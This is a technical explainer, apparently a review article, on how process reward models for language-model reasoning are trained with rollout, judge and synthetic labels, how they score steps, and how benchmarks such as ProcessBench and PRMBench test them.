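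The verifiers made different mistakes on the hardest problems in ProcessBench, which come from Omni-MATH. The verifier trained on new rollouts passed only 54.4% of the correct solutions and located 12.1% of the errors. Its false alarms would make sense if rollouts on hard problems often failed even when the steps so far were correct. The verifier trained on the judge's labels was too lenient. It passed 95.4% of the correct solutions but located only 22.3% of the errors, compared with 29.8% for the verifier trained on human labels. Rollout labels do not always cause false alarms, since the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's rollouts was also lenient and located only 4.0% of the errors.

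Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods in a "consensus filter", which kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where its first error was. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A verifier trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

The filter removes solutions in which validity and value place the first error at different steps. In the x + 1/x example, rollouts place it at step 4 and a competent judge would place it at step 2, so the filter would discard the solution. A verifier trained on the filtered data can still detect false steps that do little harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on such data, and it found the first error in 56.0% of the Omni-MATH solutions that reach a correct answer through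 a mistake, compared with 28.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K. On ProcessBench as a whole, the verifier trained on filtered data scored 73.5, while its own judge scored 61.2.

On unfiltered data, hard and soft rollout labels gave similar results, as Wang and colleagues had also found, but after filtering, hard labels were much better. Without such a filter, Luo and colleagues had found that a verifier trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels hurt a verifier's training by scoring many valid steps below 1. They also tried requiring more than one successful rollout out of eight for a positive label, and results got worse as the threshold rose.

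The ranking in the table depends on the judge. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A stronger judge would therefore probably have narrowed or closed the gap with human labels.

Even a strong judge needs a clear criterion for labelling steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that answer questions by searching for documents, using labels from QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter judge. Members of the research team checked 50 solutions and agreed with 84% of the step labels. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled 500 samples under the same rules. The paper measures agreement between the two judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judges had to decide whether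 a step added new and useful information. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, so the figure for reasoning steps is imprecise.

### Labels without reference answers

Rollouts require known correct answers, and many judges are given them too. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a method first called SPARK, uses repeated judging instead. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a judge model, Qwen3-32B, checked them without knowing the correct answers.

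In the version that worked best, the judge checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. The researchers then picked one check that matched the vote at every step as the training example. In another version, called meta-critique, the judge checked the solution once, looked for mistakes in its own check, and combined the check and this critique into a revised check.

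| How the judge produced the labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 |
| One check, revised by meta-critique | 65.8 |
| With the reference answer | 66.4 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 |

Each score belongs to a 14-billion-parameter verifier trained on the labels in question. Rahman and colleagues attribute the disappointing result for reference answers to the judge relying on them too heavily. It accepted flawed steps when the final answer was right and rejected sound steps when the answer was wrong. However, step-level voting leads by only 1.1 points, and none of the reported versions combined voting with the reference answer. The results show that extra judging can make up for a missing reference answer in mathematics, but not that having one is harmful.

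The team also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the judge's labels. Single checks by the judge matched the hand labels on 76% of steps, and the majority vote of 16 checks matched on 89%. If every check had an independent 76% chance of being right on each step, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The checks must therefore share many mistakes, which more votes by the same judge cannot remove.

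### Errors inserted on purpose

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) insert an error themselves, so they don't have to estimate where it is. They start with a chain of logical steps built from rule templates and use a symbolic prover, a program that checks logical deductions, to confirm that each step follows. They then corrupt one step and recompute everything after it as though that step were true.

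Suppose Mia is a director, every director is a member, members can vote, and non-members pay a fee. A correct chain contains the steps "Mia is a member" and "Mia can vote". A corrupted chain contains "Mia is not a member" and then "Mia pays the fee". The last step follows from the false one before it, just as the baker's third step followed from the second.

For an altered conclusion like this one, the prover checks whether the new statement follows from the earlier steps. If it does, Chi and Wang discard the example because the new conclusion is valid. Other corruptions, such as applying a rule backwards, need a different check because the result might still be true. Finally, Chi and Wang translate both chains into ordinary language, with the same names and background, so that the chains differ mainly in their reasoning.

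When errors in a symbolic chain are generated from templates, the position of the first error is known, and producing more examples requires no annotators or rollouts. However, these errors may not resemble the mistakes that language models make. On logic problems, a verifier trained on this data raised average best-of-8 accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy reached 61.5%, barely above the 61.0% achieved with a verifier adapted to mathematics.

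Transfer to mathematics was weak. The Llama model's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 without the data to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. This was still below all the scores that Zhang and colleagues obtained with labels from rollouts, judges and people, but their verifiers started from a model already specialised in mathematics.

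## How does a verifier that reads text score a step?

A text verifier is usually a language model, so its designers need a way to make it produce a number for each step. The most common way is to add a layer that outputs a score. Other designs compare the probabilities that two models assign to the same step, or have the verifier write a critique before its verdict.

### Classifiers

A classifier PRM reads the problem and the solution with a marker, often a blank line, after every step. At each marker it applies the formula of a probe to its last hidden state:

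p_t = σ(w·h_t + b),

where h_t is the hidden state after step t. Unlike a probe's training, a classifier's training adjusts the whole language model as well as w and b. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so h_t depends only on the prefix that ends at step t, and a single pass over the solution produces every score.

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, give the usual training loss, which is called binary cross-entropy:

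L = −(1/T) × the sum over steps of [c_t log p_t + (1 − c_t) log(1 − p_t)].

Here T is the number of steps and c_t is the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A correct step adds 0.11 to the sum if the verifier scores it 0.9 and 2.30 if the verifier scores it 0.1, so the loss is largest when the verifier is confidently wrong. The label can also be soft. If five of eight rollouts from a step succeed, its label is 5/8, and the loss is lowest when the verifier's score is also 5/8.

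Some researchers minimise the squared difference between score and label instead of cross-entropy. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) describes squared error as more sensitive to outlying labels. In Li and Li's experiments, verifiers trained with squared error usually picked fewer correct solutions than those trained with cross-entropy.

The classifier can also learn to predict where the first error is. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the probability that step j is the first error is

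p_1 × p_2 × … × p_(j−1) × (1 − p_j),

and the probability that there is no error is the product of all the scores. Training raises the probability of the labelled position. Steps after the first error drop out of this loss, which avoids having to decide whether a step like the baker's third is correct.

### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N needs one score for each solution, so the step scores have to become a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Li and Li take the lowest. The two rules can choose different solutions:

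| | Step scores | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Solution B | 0.98, 0.80, 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The minimum favours A because B contains the most doubtful step. The product favours B because A has six chances to go wrong.

The right rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and B is the better choice. But if the verifier routinely gives correct steps 0.90, the product lowers A's score just because A is longer. The minimum avoids this, but it gives a solution with one doubtful step the same score as a solution with five equally doubtful steps.

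Neither the product nor the minimum suits a verifier that predicts value. Suppose the x + 1/x solution had gone on from step 3 to the correct answer, with values of 0.75, 0.625, 0.875 and 1. The product would be 0.41 and the minimum 0.625, even though the solution is correct. Only the last score is needed, because each value already reflects everything before it.

### Ranking the steps

Cross-entropy loss is computed on each step separately. Li and Li's method, PQM, instead trains the verifier to rank the steps of a solution by value. It represents a step's value V by its log-odds, Q = log(V/(1 − V)), which can be any real number.

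The ordering assumes that a strong generator's next step after a sound prefix is much more likely to be right than wrong, and that the generator succeeds more often from sound prefixes than from flawed ones. Suppose its next step is correct 90% of the time, and it reaches the answer 80% of the time after a correct step and 10% of the time after a wrong one. The value before the step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A correct step raises it slightly, to 0.80, while a wrong one cuts it to 0.10. Li and Li prove that, under this assumption, value rises with each correct step and falls with each wrong one, with a large gap between the values after correct steps and those after wrong ones.

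PQM's loss has one term for each correct step k, plus a similar term for the starting point, whose score is fixed at 0. The term for step k is

−log [ e^(Q_k) ÷ (A + B) ],

where A is the sum of e^Q over the starting point and the correct steps up to and including k, and B is the sum of e^(Q + ζ) over the wrong steps. The margin ζ makes the wrong steps count as though they had scored higher, which forces the verifier to push them further down. Take a solution with one correct step scored 1 and one wrong step scored −2. With ζ = 4, the correct step's term is 1.41. Lowering the wrong step's score to −6 reduces the term to 0.35.

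Li and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on Math-Shepherd's labels and had it choose among 128 solutions to each of the 500 held-out MATH problems. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions, PQM's choices were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 39.8% for cross-entropy. This was PQM's most favourable comparison. With two weaker generators, PQM led by only 2 to 3 points at the better of two margin settings and did slightly worse than cross-entropy at the other.

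In one of their examples, a model solving x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 correctly gets to x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x, but its fourth step loses a minus sign and gives x² − 8x + 5 = 2x. The cross-entropy verifier's score falls from 0.85 to 0.63 at this step, while PQM's score, converted back to a probability, falls from 0.48 to 0.004. PQM makes the error much easier to see, but a cutoff of 0.5 would also have rejected the three correct steps. PQM's loss depends on the gaps between scores, so it does little to make any one score accurate as a probability.

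The theory also assumes that valid steps raise value. To check this, Li and Li sampled 32 rollouts from each step of 256 solutions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a strong generator. Estimated values were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. With a weaker generator this ordering can fail, as it does at step 4 of the x + 1/x example, which is valid.

### Comparing two models' probabilities

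All the verifiers above need step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get step scores from a model trained only on final-answer labels. They start with two copies of a language model, train one and leave the other, the reference model, unchanged. The reward for a complete solution y is

r(y) = β log [π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, and β is a constant. Training applies cross-entropy to σ(r(y)), so it raises the reward of solutions with right answers and lowers the reward of the others.

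A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum over tokens, which can stop at any point. Stopping after step t gives a score for the prefix:

q_t = β log [π(prefix) ÷ π_ref(prefix)].

The reward for step t is q_t − q_(t−1), which is β times the log-ratio summed over that step's tokens. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM.

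It is not obvious that q_t should mean anything, since training never scored a prefix. The reason it does is a short calculation. Imagine drawing continuations of the prefix from the reference model and averaging π(y)/π_ref(y) over them:

1. The ratio for a complete solution is the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the continuation.
2. The prefix is the same in every draw, so its ratio is a constant factor.
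3. The average of the continuation's ratio is the sum of π_ref × (π ÷ π_ref) over all continuations. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of π, which is 1.

The average is therefore just the ratio for the prefix. Since π(y)/π_ref(y) equals e^(r(y)/β), it follows that

q_t = β log [average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's continuations].

The prefix score q_t summarises the rewards that complete solutions would receive if the reference model continued from that point, without the need to sample those solutions. If the outcome reward is accurate, q_t behaves like a value. It lies between the average reward, which corresponds to a soft rollout label, and the highest reward, which corresponds to a hard one. A large β moves it towards the average and a small β towards the highest.

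Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05, which makes a prefix's score close to the maximum reward among its continuations. Suppose the reward for a right solution is 1 higher than for a wrong one. A prefix with one successful continuation in eight then scores only about 0.10 (0.05 × log 8) lower than a prefix whose continuations all succeed. If the score were the average reward, the difference would be 0.875.

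The calculation also holds for any two models, trained or not, so it doesn't guarantee that the scores are good. Their quality depends on how well the outcome reward generalises to continuations outside the training data. The ratio's average over the reference model's solutions to a problem is also always 1, so those solutions cannot all receive positive rewards, even if they are all correct. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing attempts at one problem than to judging an attempt on its own.

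In the experiments, verifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three generators. A version trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions averaged 50.4% on MATH, and the version with the cross-entropy loss averaged 48.4%. A classifier trained on Math-Shepherd-style rollout labels for the same data averaged 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation to develop as the cross-entropy version. Choosing by the probability that the model gave to each step before this training already averaged 45.8%. The cross-entropy version did worse than majority voting until Yuan and colleagues used its scores to weight the votes. Further training on rollout labels for steps did not help. A later method, PRIME, uses the same ratio to reward a generator during training.

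### Finding the weakest step from outcome labels

An implicit PRM adds up the rewards of all the steps, so the outcome label doesn't identify the faulty step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead assume that a solution fails if and only if it contains an error. Their verifier is an ordinary classifier, except that p_t is now the probability that the prefix ending at step t contains an error. During training, they combine these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution and compare it with the final-answer label.

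Taking the largest p_t would be the most direct way to combine them, but it failed. The last prefix is the whole solution, so the verifier could predict the outcome from that alone, and it soon gave the same uninformative score to every earlier prefix. It had turned into an ORM. Jia and colleagues therefore use a weighted average:

prediction = the sum of w_t × p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) ÷ (the sum of e^(p/α) over all prefixes).

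Prefixes with a higher error probability get more weight, but every prefix gets some, so all of them contribute to training. A smaller constant α puts more of the weight on the worst prefixes. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.48, while the formula gives 0.61 with α = 1 and 0.85 with α = 0.2.

Jia and colleagues prove that, if α is small enough and the data meet a mild condition, only labelling every prefix correctly minimises the expected loss. But their main experiments used α = 1. Since p_t is between 0 and 1, the largest weight is then at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest, so the result is closer to an average than to a minimum.

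The method still did better at finding errors than others trained on the same Math-Shepherd solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its average F1 on ProcessBench was 40.2, compared with 38.1 for PQM and 32.5 for an implicit PRM. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 37.6, compared with 30.9 for the next best method. Jia and colleagues chose α using scores on one of the four parts of ProcessBench, which gives their method a small advantage. On the hardest part, Omni-MATH, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 19.9, below both PQM and the implicit PRM.

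The baker's solution violates the method's assumption because it contains errors but reaches the right answer. A separate experiment suggests that such cases matter. Jia and colleagues reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to one label per solution, which recorded whether the solution contained any error, not whether its answer was right. With α = 0.2, a verifier trained on these labels performed nearly as well as one trained on the step labels.

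### Verifiers that write a critique

A generative verifier can work through the solution in writing before judging it, while a classifier has to judge in one pass over the text. Rahman and colleagues trained three forms of generative verifier. The first outputs only a yes or no on the final answer, the second adds a verdict on every step, and the third also writes a reason before each verdict. *GenPRM* also runs code to check a step before judging it.

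Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, asked how many step labels such a verifier needs. They first tried reasoning models as judges without further training. Small changes to the instructions moved the F1 score by up to 3 or 4 points, and many critiques never reached a verdict because the model looped or began solving the problem itself.

To fix this, they had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, write critiques of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. These critiques cover about 8,000 labelled steps. Fine-tuning a reasoning model to reproduce them, token by token, gives ThinkPRM. To score a solution, ThinkPRM writes its critique, then the system appends the question of whether the solution is correct and calculates

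score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)).

ThinkPRM was compared with a classifier built from the same model and trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher than the classifier. When a 1.5-billion-parameter version guided a search on 100 MATH problems, it did better by about 5 points. ThinkPRM also did better outside mathematics, by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming, although the physics set has only 86 questions, so 8% is about seven of them. Liu and colleagues' survey also found that generative verifiers typically do better than classifiers built on the same model, and that classifiers in particular struggle with unfamiliar kinds of problem.

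ThinkPRM received more supervision than the label counts suggest. Each critique it learned from contains around 1,000 tokens of reasoning by a 32-billion-parameter model, and the classifier was trained on none of this reasoning. The human labels were still important for choosing the critiques. When Khalifa and colleagues instead kept critiques that were right about the final answer, regardless of the steps, they had almost twice as many critiques, but the resulting verifier was clearly worse.

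Writing out a critique also introduces errors. After ThinkPRM judges a step incorrect, it is more likely to reject later steps. Its scores also cluster near 0 and 1, which makes the solutions it accepts harder to rank. Averaging the scores from several critiques of the same solution improves selection, and so does asking the model to recheck its critique. The two methods perform about equally well for the same number of tokens.

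### Rewarding only the final verdict

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained generative verifiers without step labels too. Their method, TIPS, has the model write a critique, then a label for every step, then a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model labels the steps.

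For each solution, the model writes several critiques, and training compares each critique's reward with the group's average. If six of eight critiques reach the right verdict, the average is 0.75, so training makes those six more likely, with a weight of +0.25 each, and the other two less likely, with a weight of −0.75 each. The weight applies to every token in the critique. A critique that finds the real mistake is more likely to end in the right verdict, so training should favour careful checking of steps.

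In the table, every verifier is built on the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Verifier | Labels used in training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, 3,200 solutions | Final answers | 26.7 |
| Implicit PRM, 197,000 solutions | Final answers | 41.5 |
| Classifier with *SCAN*'s labels | Rollouts | 61.7 |
| Critiques without training | None | 63.8 |
| TIPS, 3,200 solutions | Final answers | 77.7 |

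A version of the model that reasons at greater length improved from 60.3 to 85.2. The new score is higher than the 78.3 of a 72-billion-parameter classifier trained on rollout and model-judge labels, but lower than o1-mini's 87.9.

Most of the improvement from training depends on the written critique. When Fan and colleagues had the model output its labels directly, the same training raised F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with critiques. The improvement also doesn't come from getting better at mathematics. Training the same model to solve problems raised its score on one competition, lowered it on another, and reduced its F1 by about a point.

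Fan and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let D be whether the solution is right, Y the true step labels, Z the critique and R what the model can tell from reading the solution before it writes. They prove that

information in Z about Y ≥ H(D given R) − H(verdict error) − H(D given Y and R),

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose that the outcome looks like a coin toss before the critique, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, that 10% of verdicts are wrong, which is 0.47 bits, and that the step labels settle the outcome. The critique must then contain at least 0.53 bits about the step labels. But knowing that a solution contains an error somewhere is already information about its step labels. A critique could meet the bound without locating the error, so the theory does not explain why TIPS gets better at doing that.

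The two abilities do not always improve together. When they trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts on final answers improved quickly, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. Transfer was also weaker for agents that use tools, where a run can fail because the agent left out a necessary action. On these runs, the longer-reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

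Finding errors more accurately hardly helped that model select correct solutions. In best-of-8 selection on five sets of mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 72.8% before training to 73.3% after, compared with 67.8% for majority voting. Before training, the model could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones even when it put the first error in the wrong place.

### The cost of reading and writing

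Every text verifier has to process a solution again after the generator has written it. A classifier does this in one pass per candidate. An implicit PRM needs two passes, one for each model, although Yuan and colleagues found that they could drop the reference model when choosing solutions with little or no loss of accuracy. Generative verifiers read the candidate and then write a long critique. At about 1,000 tokens per critique, the average in ThinkPRM's training data, judging 64 solutions once each means writing about 66,000 tokens. Checking every partial solution during a search takes even more computation.

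One way to reduce this is to spend less effort on candidates that are clearly good or clearly bad. *GICA*, by Amiri, V and colleagues, treats selection as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly uses the results so far to decide which option to test next. The method also shares information between related steps in different solutions, so one critique can inform the estimates for several candidates. On three sets of mathematics problems, it matched the accuracy of checking every step of every solution. It used 4.6 times fewer verifier calls and ran 4.5 times faster than competing bandit methods, which are also designed to save calls. The remaining critiques still require a second model to read the solution from the beginning, which a verifier using the generator's own hidden states could avoid.

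## How are step verifiers tested?

Researchers test whether a step verifier finds the first error in a solution, whether it recognises particular kinds of error, and whether its scores help a generator reach more correct answers. A verifier can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Finding the first error

The usual test is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and half of the solutions for each set reach the right answer. The models had split their work into steps of very different lengths, so the researchers had another language model divide it again more evenly.

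For each solution, a verifier must either name the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct. Steps after the first error don't count, so no one has to classify steps like the baker's third step.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so they were shown a reference solution, which PRM800K's annotators were not. Three annotators marked each solution. If they disagreed, others joined until three gave the same answer, up to five in total. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three annotators agreed.

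The score is

F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b),

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. This harmonic mean is low whenever either share is low. A verifier that never reports an error has b = 1 and a = 0, so it scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. A verifier that always blames the first step also scores zero, because it rejects every correct solution. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's rollouts, which located only 4.0% of the errors on Omni-MATH, got an F1 of 7.7 there despite accepting 95.0% of the correct solutions.

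A verifier that outputs scores needs a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses 0.5. For PRMs whose scores are not probabilities of correctness, Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of the test, while Jia and colleagues used the MATH part. Published results for such verifiers are therefore not strictly comparable.

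In late 2024, the PRMs that other groups had released scored between 26.6 and 42.1, and one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. General language models asked to find the error often did better, with GPT-4o scoring 61.9 and o1-mini 87.9. The gap was wider on harder problems. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the best released PRM's score fell from 70.8 to 21.0, while o1-mini's fell only from 93.2 to 82.4.

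By 2026, much smaller verifiers had overtaken GPT-4o's score, and the 4-billion-parameter TIPS verifier reached 85.2. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 84.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash, 81.0 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 80.1 for GPT-5.5. All three general models scored below o1-mini's 2024 result, although they are much better at mathematics. They may be applying a stricter standard than the annotators did. On Sun and colleagues' own test, which covers science and logic, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the marked error in 41.7% of flawed solutions. If some of those steps are wrong, the score understates the model's ability. Experts would have to re-examine the disputed steps to find out.

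ProcessBench also gives some verifiers information that they would not have during a search. A classifier's score for a step depends only on the prefix, but a language model asked to find the error reads the whole solution, including the final answer. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, built a verifier that deliberately uses this extra information. For each step, it reads its own verdicts on the earlier steps and the text of all the later ones. Hiding the later steps from a 4-billion-parameter version lowered its F1 from 72.3 to 56.3, though part of this drop may be because the model had learned to rely on them. Even so, a high score on ProcessBench does not show that a verifier can judge unfinished reasoning.

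### Different kinds of error

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) labelled every step, including those after the first error, and tested nine abilities separately. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a chosen type of error. This produced most of the benchmark's 6,216 solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of them and judged more than 92% of the changes correct.

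The nine abilities fall into three groups:

- **Simplicity** covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- **Soundness** covers steps that contradict known facts or other steps, use a rule where it does not apply, or state something false with great confidence.
- **Sensitivity** covers missing conditions, subtly altered statements, and the ability to accept several correct solutions to one problem.

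The benchmark's score combines an F1 score for detecting wrong steps with one for recognising correct steps. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the results cannot be compared with those on ProcessBench. Random guessing scores 50.0, and people scored 83.8. The 14 open PRMs in the original study averaged 57.7, and the best language model reached 68.8. In 2026, the 14-billion-parameter GPRM reached 74.6.

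Labels on every step make it easy to see when a verifier is too lenient. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. Scores in PRMBench's separate categories also need careful interpretation. The open PRMs averaged 50.5 on redundant steps, about the same as guessing. But a redundant step can be valid, so a verifier trained to judge validity should accept it, which PRMBench counts as a mistake. The category for multiple correct solutions contains no errors, so a verifier can do well there by accepting everything. One small model scored 100.0 in that category and 52.6 overall.

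### Selection and search

The third way to test a verifier is to use it. In best-of-N, the verifier only chooses among N existing solutions, so its accuracy cannot exceed pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of those solutions is right.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six sets of mathematics problems. A single attempt was right 41.0% of the time, and majority voting was right 48.0% of the time. At least one of the eight solutions was right 61.4% of the time, which is the highest score that choosing among them could achieve. The 14-billion-parameter GPRM reached 51.0%, a gain of 3.0 points over majority voting out of a possible 13.4. Only one of the seven PRMs from other groups did better than majority voting.

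They also tested a guided search in which the verifier compared eight candidates for each step and kept only the one it rated best. This tests more directly how well a verifier judges unfinished solutions, but a mistake early in the search can spoil every later step. Seven of the eight PRMs from other groups gave lower accuracy than majority voting over eight complete solutions. GPRM's accuracy was 55.0%.

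This search can exceed pass@8 because each chosen step leads to new candidates that were not in the original eight solutions. On the 40 AMC23 competition problems, the larger GPRM reached 87.5%, compared with a pass@8 of 82.5%, a difference of two problems. GPRM also had the advantage of again reading whole solutions, because the generator completed every candidate before GPRM scored it. Completing the candidates took 72% more tokens than scoring the bare steps, which gave an average of only 48.6%.

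### What best-of-N rewards

Best-of-N counts a verifier's choice as correct if the final answer is right, even if the steps are wrong. Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of training labels appears above, argue that it therefore rewards verifiers for predicting whether the answer is right, not for checking the steps.

They first point out that generators often reach right answers through wrong steps. In ProcessBench, annotators found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and, as mentioned earlier, 51.8% from Omni-MATH. A strict verifier gives these solutions low scores, which does no harm if the pool also contains a sound solution. But if every candidate is flawed, a strict verifier gives them all low scores, including the one that happens to end in the right answer, while a verifier that predicts whether the answer is right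 may still pick it.

Most PRMs fail to notice wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues took the cases of this kind in ProcessBench and measured how often each PRM located the error. Every PRM from another group averaged below 30%, while their own 7- and 72-billion-parameter PRMs averaged 53.9% and 58.1%. Missing these errors does not lower a PRM's score in best-of-N tests.

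Third, four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that these PRMs have drifted towards judging outcomes. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because a verifier that predicts value should do the same on many failed solutions, where the chance of success often stays above zero until the wrong answer is written down. At least one of the four, Math-Shepherd's, learned from rollout labels.

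Best-of-8 accuracy can be nearly the same for two verifiers that differ greatly in their ability to find errors. The clearest evidence comes from two 72-billion-parameter models in the same study, an outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM). When each model chose among eight solutions, the ORM's choice was correct 68.9% of the time and the PRM's 69.3%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find errors, the ORM scored each prefix in turn and reached an F1 of 38.9, while the PRM reached 78.3.

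Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch across seven PRMs. The rank correlation between their PRMBench scores and their best-of-8 accuracy was −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the best-of-8 results all lay between 72.7% and 75.1%, so small random differences could have changed the order. Best-of-8 is therefore poor at ranking PRMs, but checking steps and choosing answers may still be related skills.

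Best-of-N is a bad test of the safety argument for process supervision, which depends on the verifier detecting bad reasoning even when the result is good. It can still be a useful test for someone who only wants more right answers.

### AUROC and PR-AUC

The result of a test that uses a cutoff depends on how well the scores separate correct items from incorrect ones and on whether the cutoff is in the right place. AUROC measures only the separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A perfect verifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

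AUROC can be high even when a verifier cannot tell one attempt at a problem from another. Suppose a generator makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten at a hard problem and gets one right. A verifier gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy problem and 0.2 to every attempt at the hard one. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and ranks one incorrectly, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within-problem AUROC uses only pairs of attempts at the same problem. Here it is 0.5, because every such pair is a tie. Best-of-N depends on within-problem AUROC, since it always compares attempts at the same problem.

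When wrong steps are rare, researchers sometimes report the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. Both change with the cutoff for flagging a step, and the curve plots precision against recall as the cutoff moves.

A verifier's precision, the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong, depends on how common errors are. If half of all steps are wrong, a verifier that flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones has a precision of 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89. If only 5% are wrong, its precision falls to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or 0.30. Its AUROC is the same in both cases because it distinguishes wrong steps from correct ones equally well.

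A verifier that guesses at random has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of wrong steps, because its precision equals that share at every cutoff. In PRMBench, where about 16% of steps are wrong, guessing would give roughly 0.16. A PR-AUC of 0.5 would be well above chance there, but no better than chance on data where half the steps are wrong. If the task were to find correct steps instead, guessing on PRMBench would give about 0.84.

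Both measures need a label for every step, but ProcessBench marks only the first error. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels all later steps as wrong, while acknowledging that this may not match real reasoning. This rule also makes a step's position help predict its label. If the fourth of six steps is the first error, steps 4 to 6 all count as wrong. A score that falls from each step to the next would then have a perfect AUROC on that solution, even if it ignored the content of the steps.

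### How reliable are the labels?

Even experts often disagree about where reasoning fails. The table shows how often ProcessBench's first three annotators agreed on the solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

| Source of problems | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

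Overall, the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the solutions in the table. The table excludes the dropped solutions, nearly all of which were cases of disagreement. With those included, the three agreed on about 46% of the solutions they read.

Dropping disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier. The dropped solutions probably include many subtle errors, where a verifier would be most useful. Sun and colleagues dropped fewer solutions, about 15%, by having annotators who disagreed read and answer each other's reasons. All three annotators then agreed on 76.4% of the remaining solutions, although some of that agreement may reflect persuasion.

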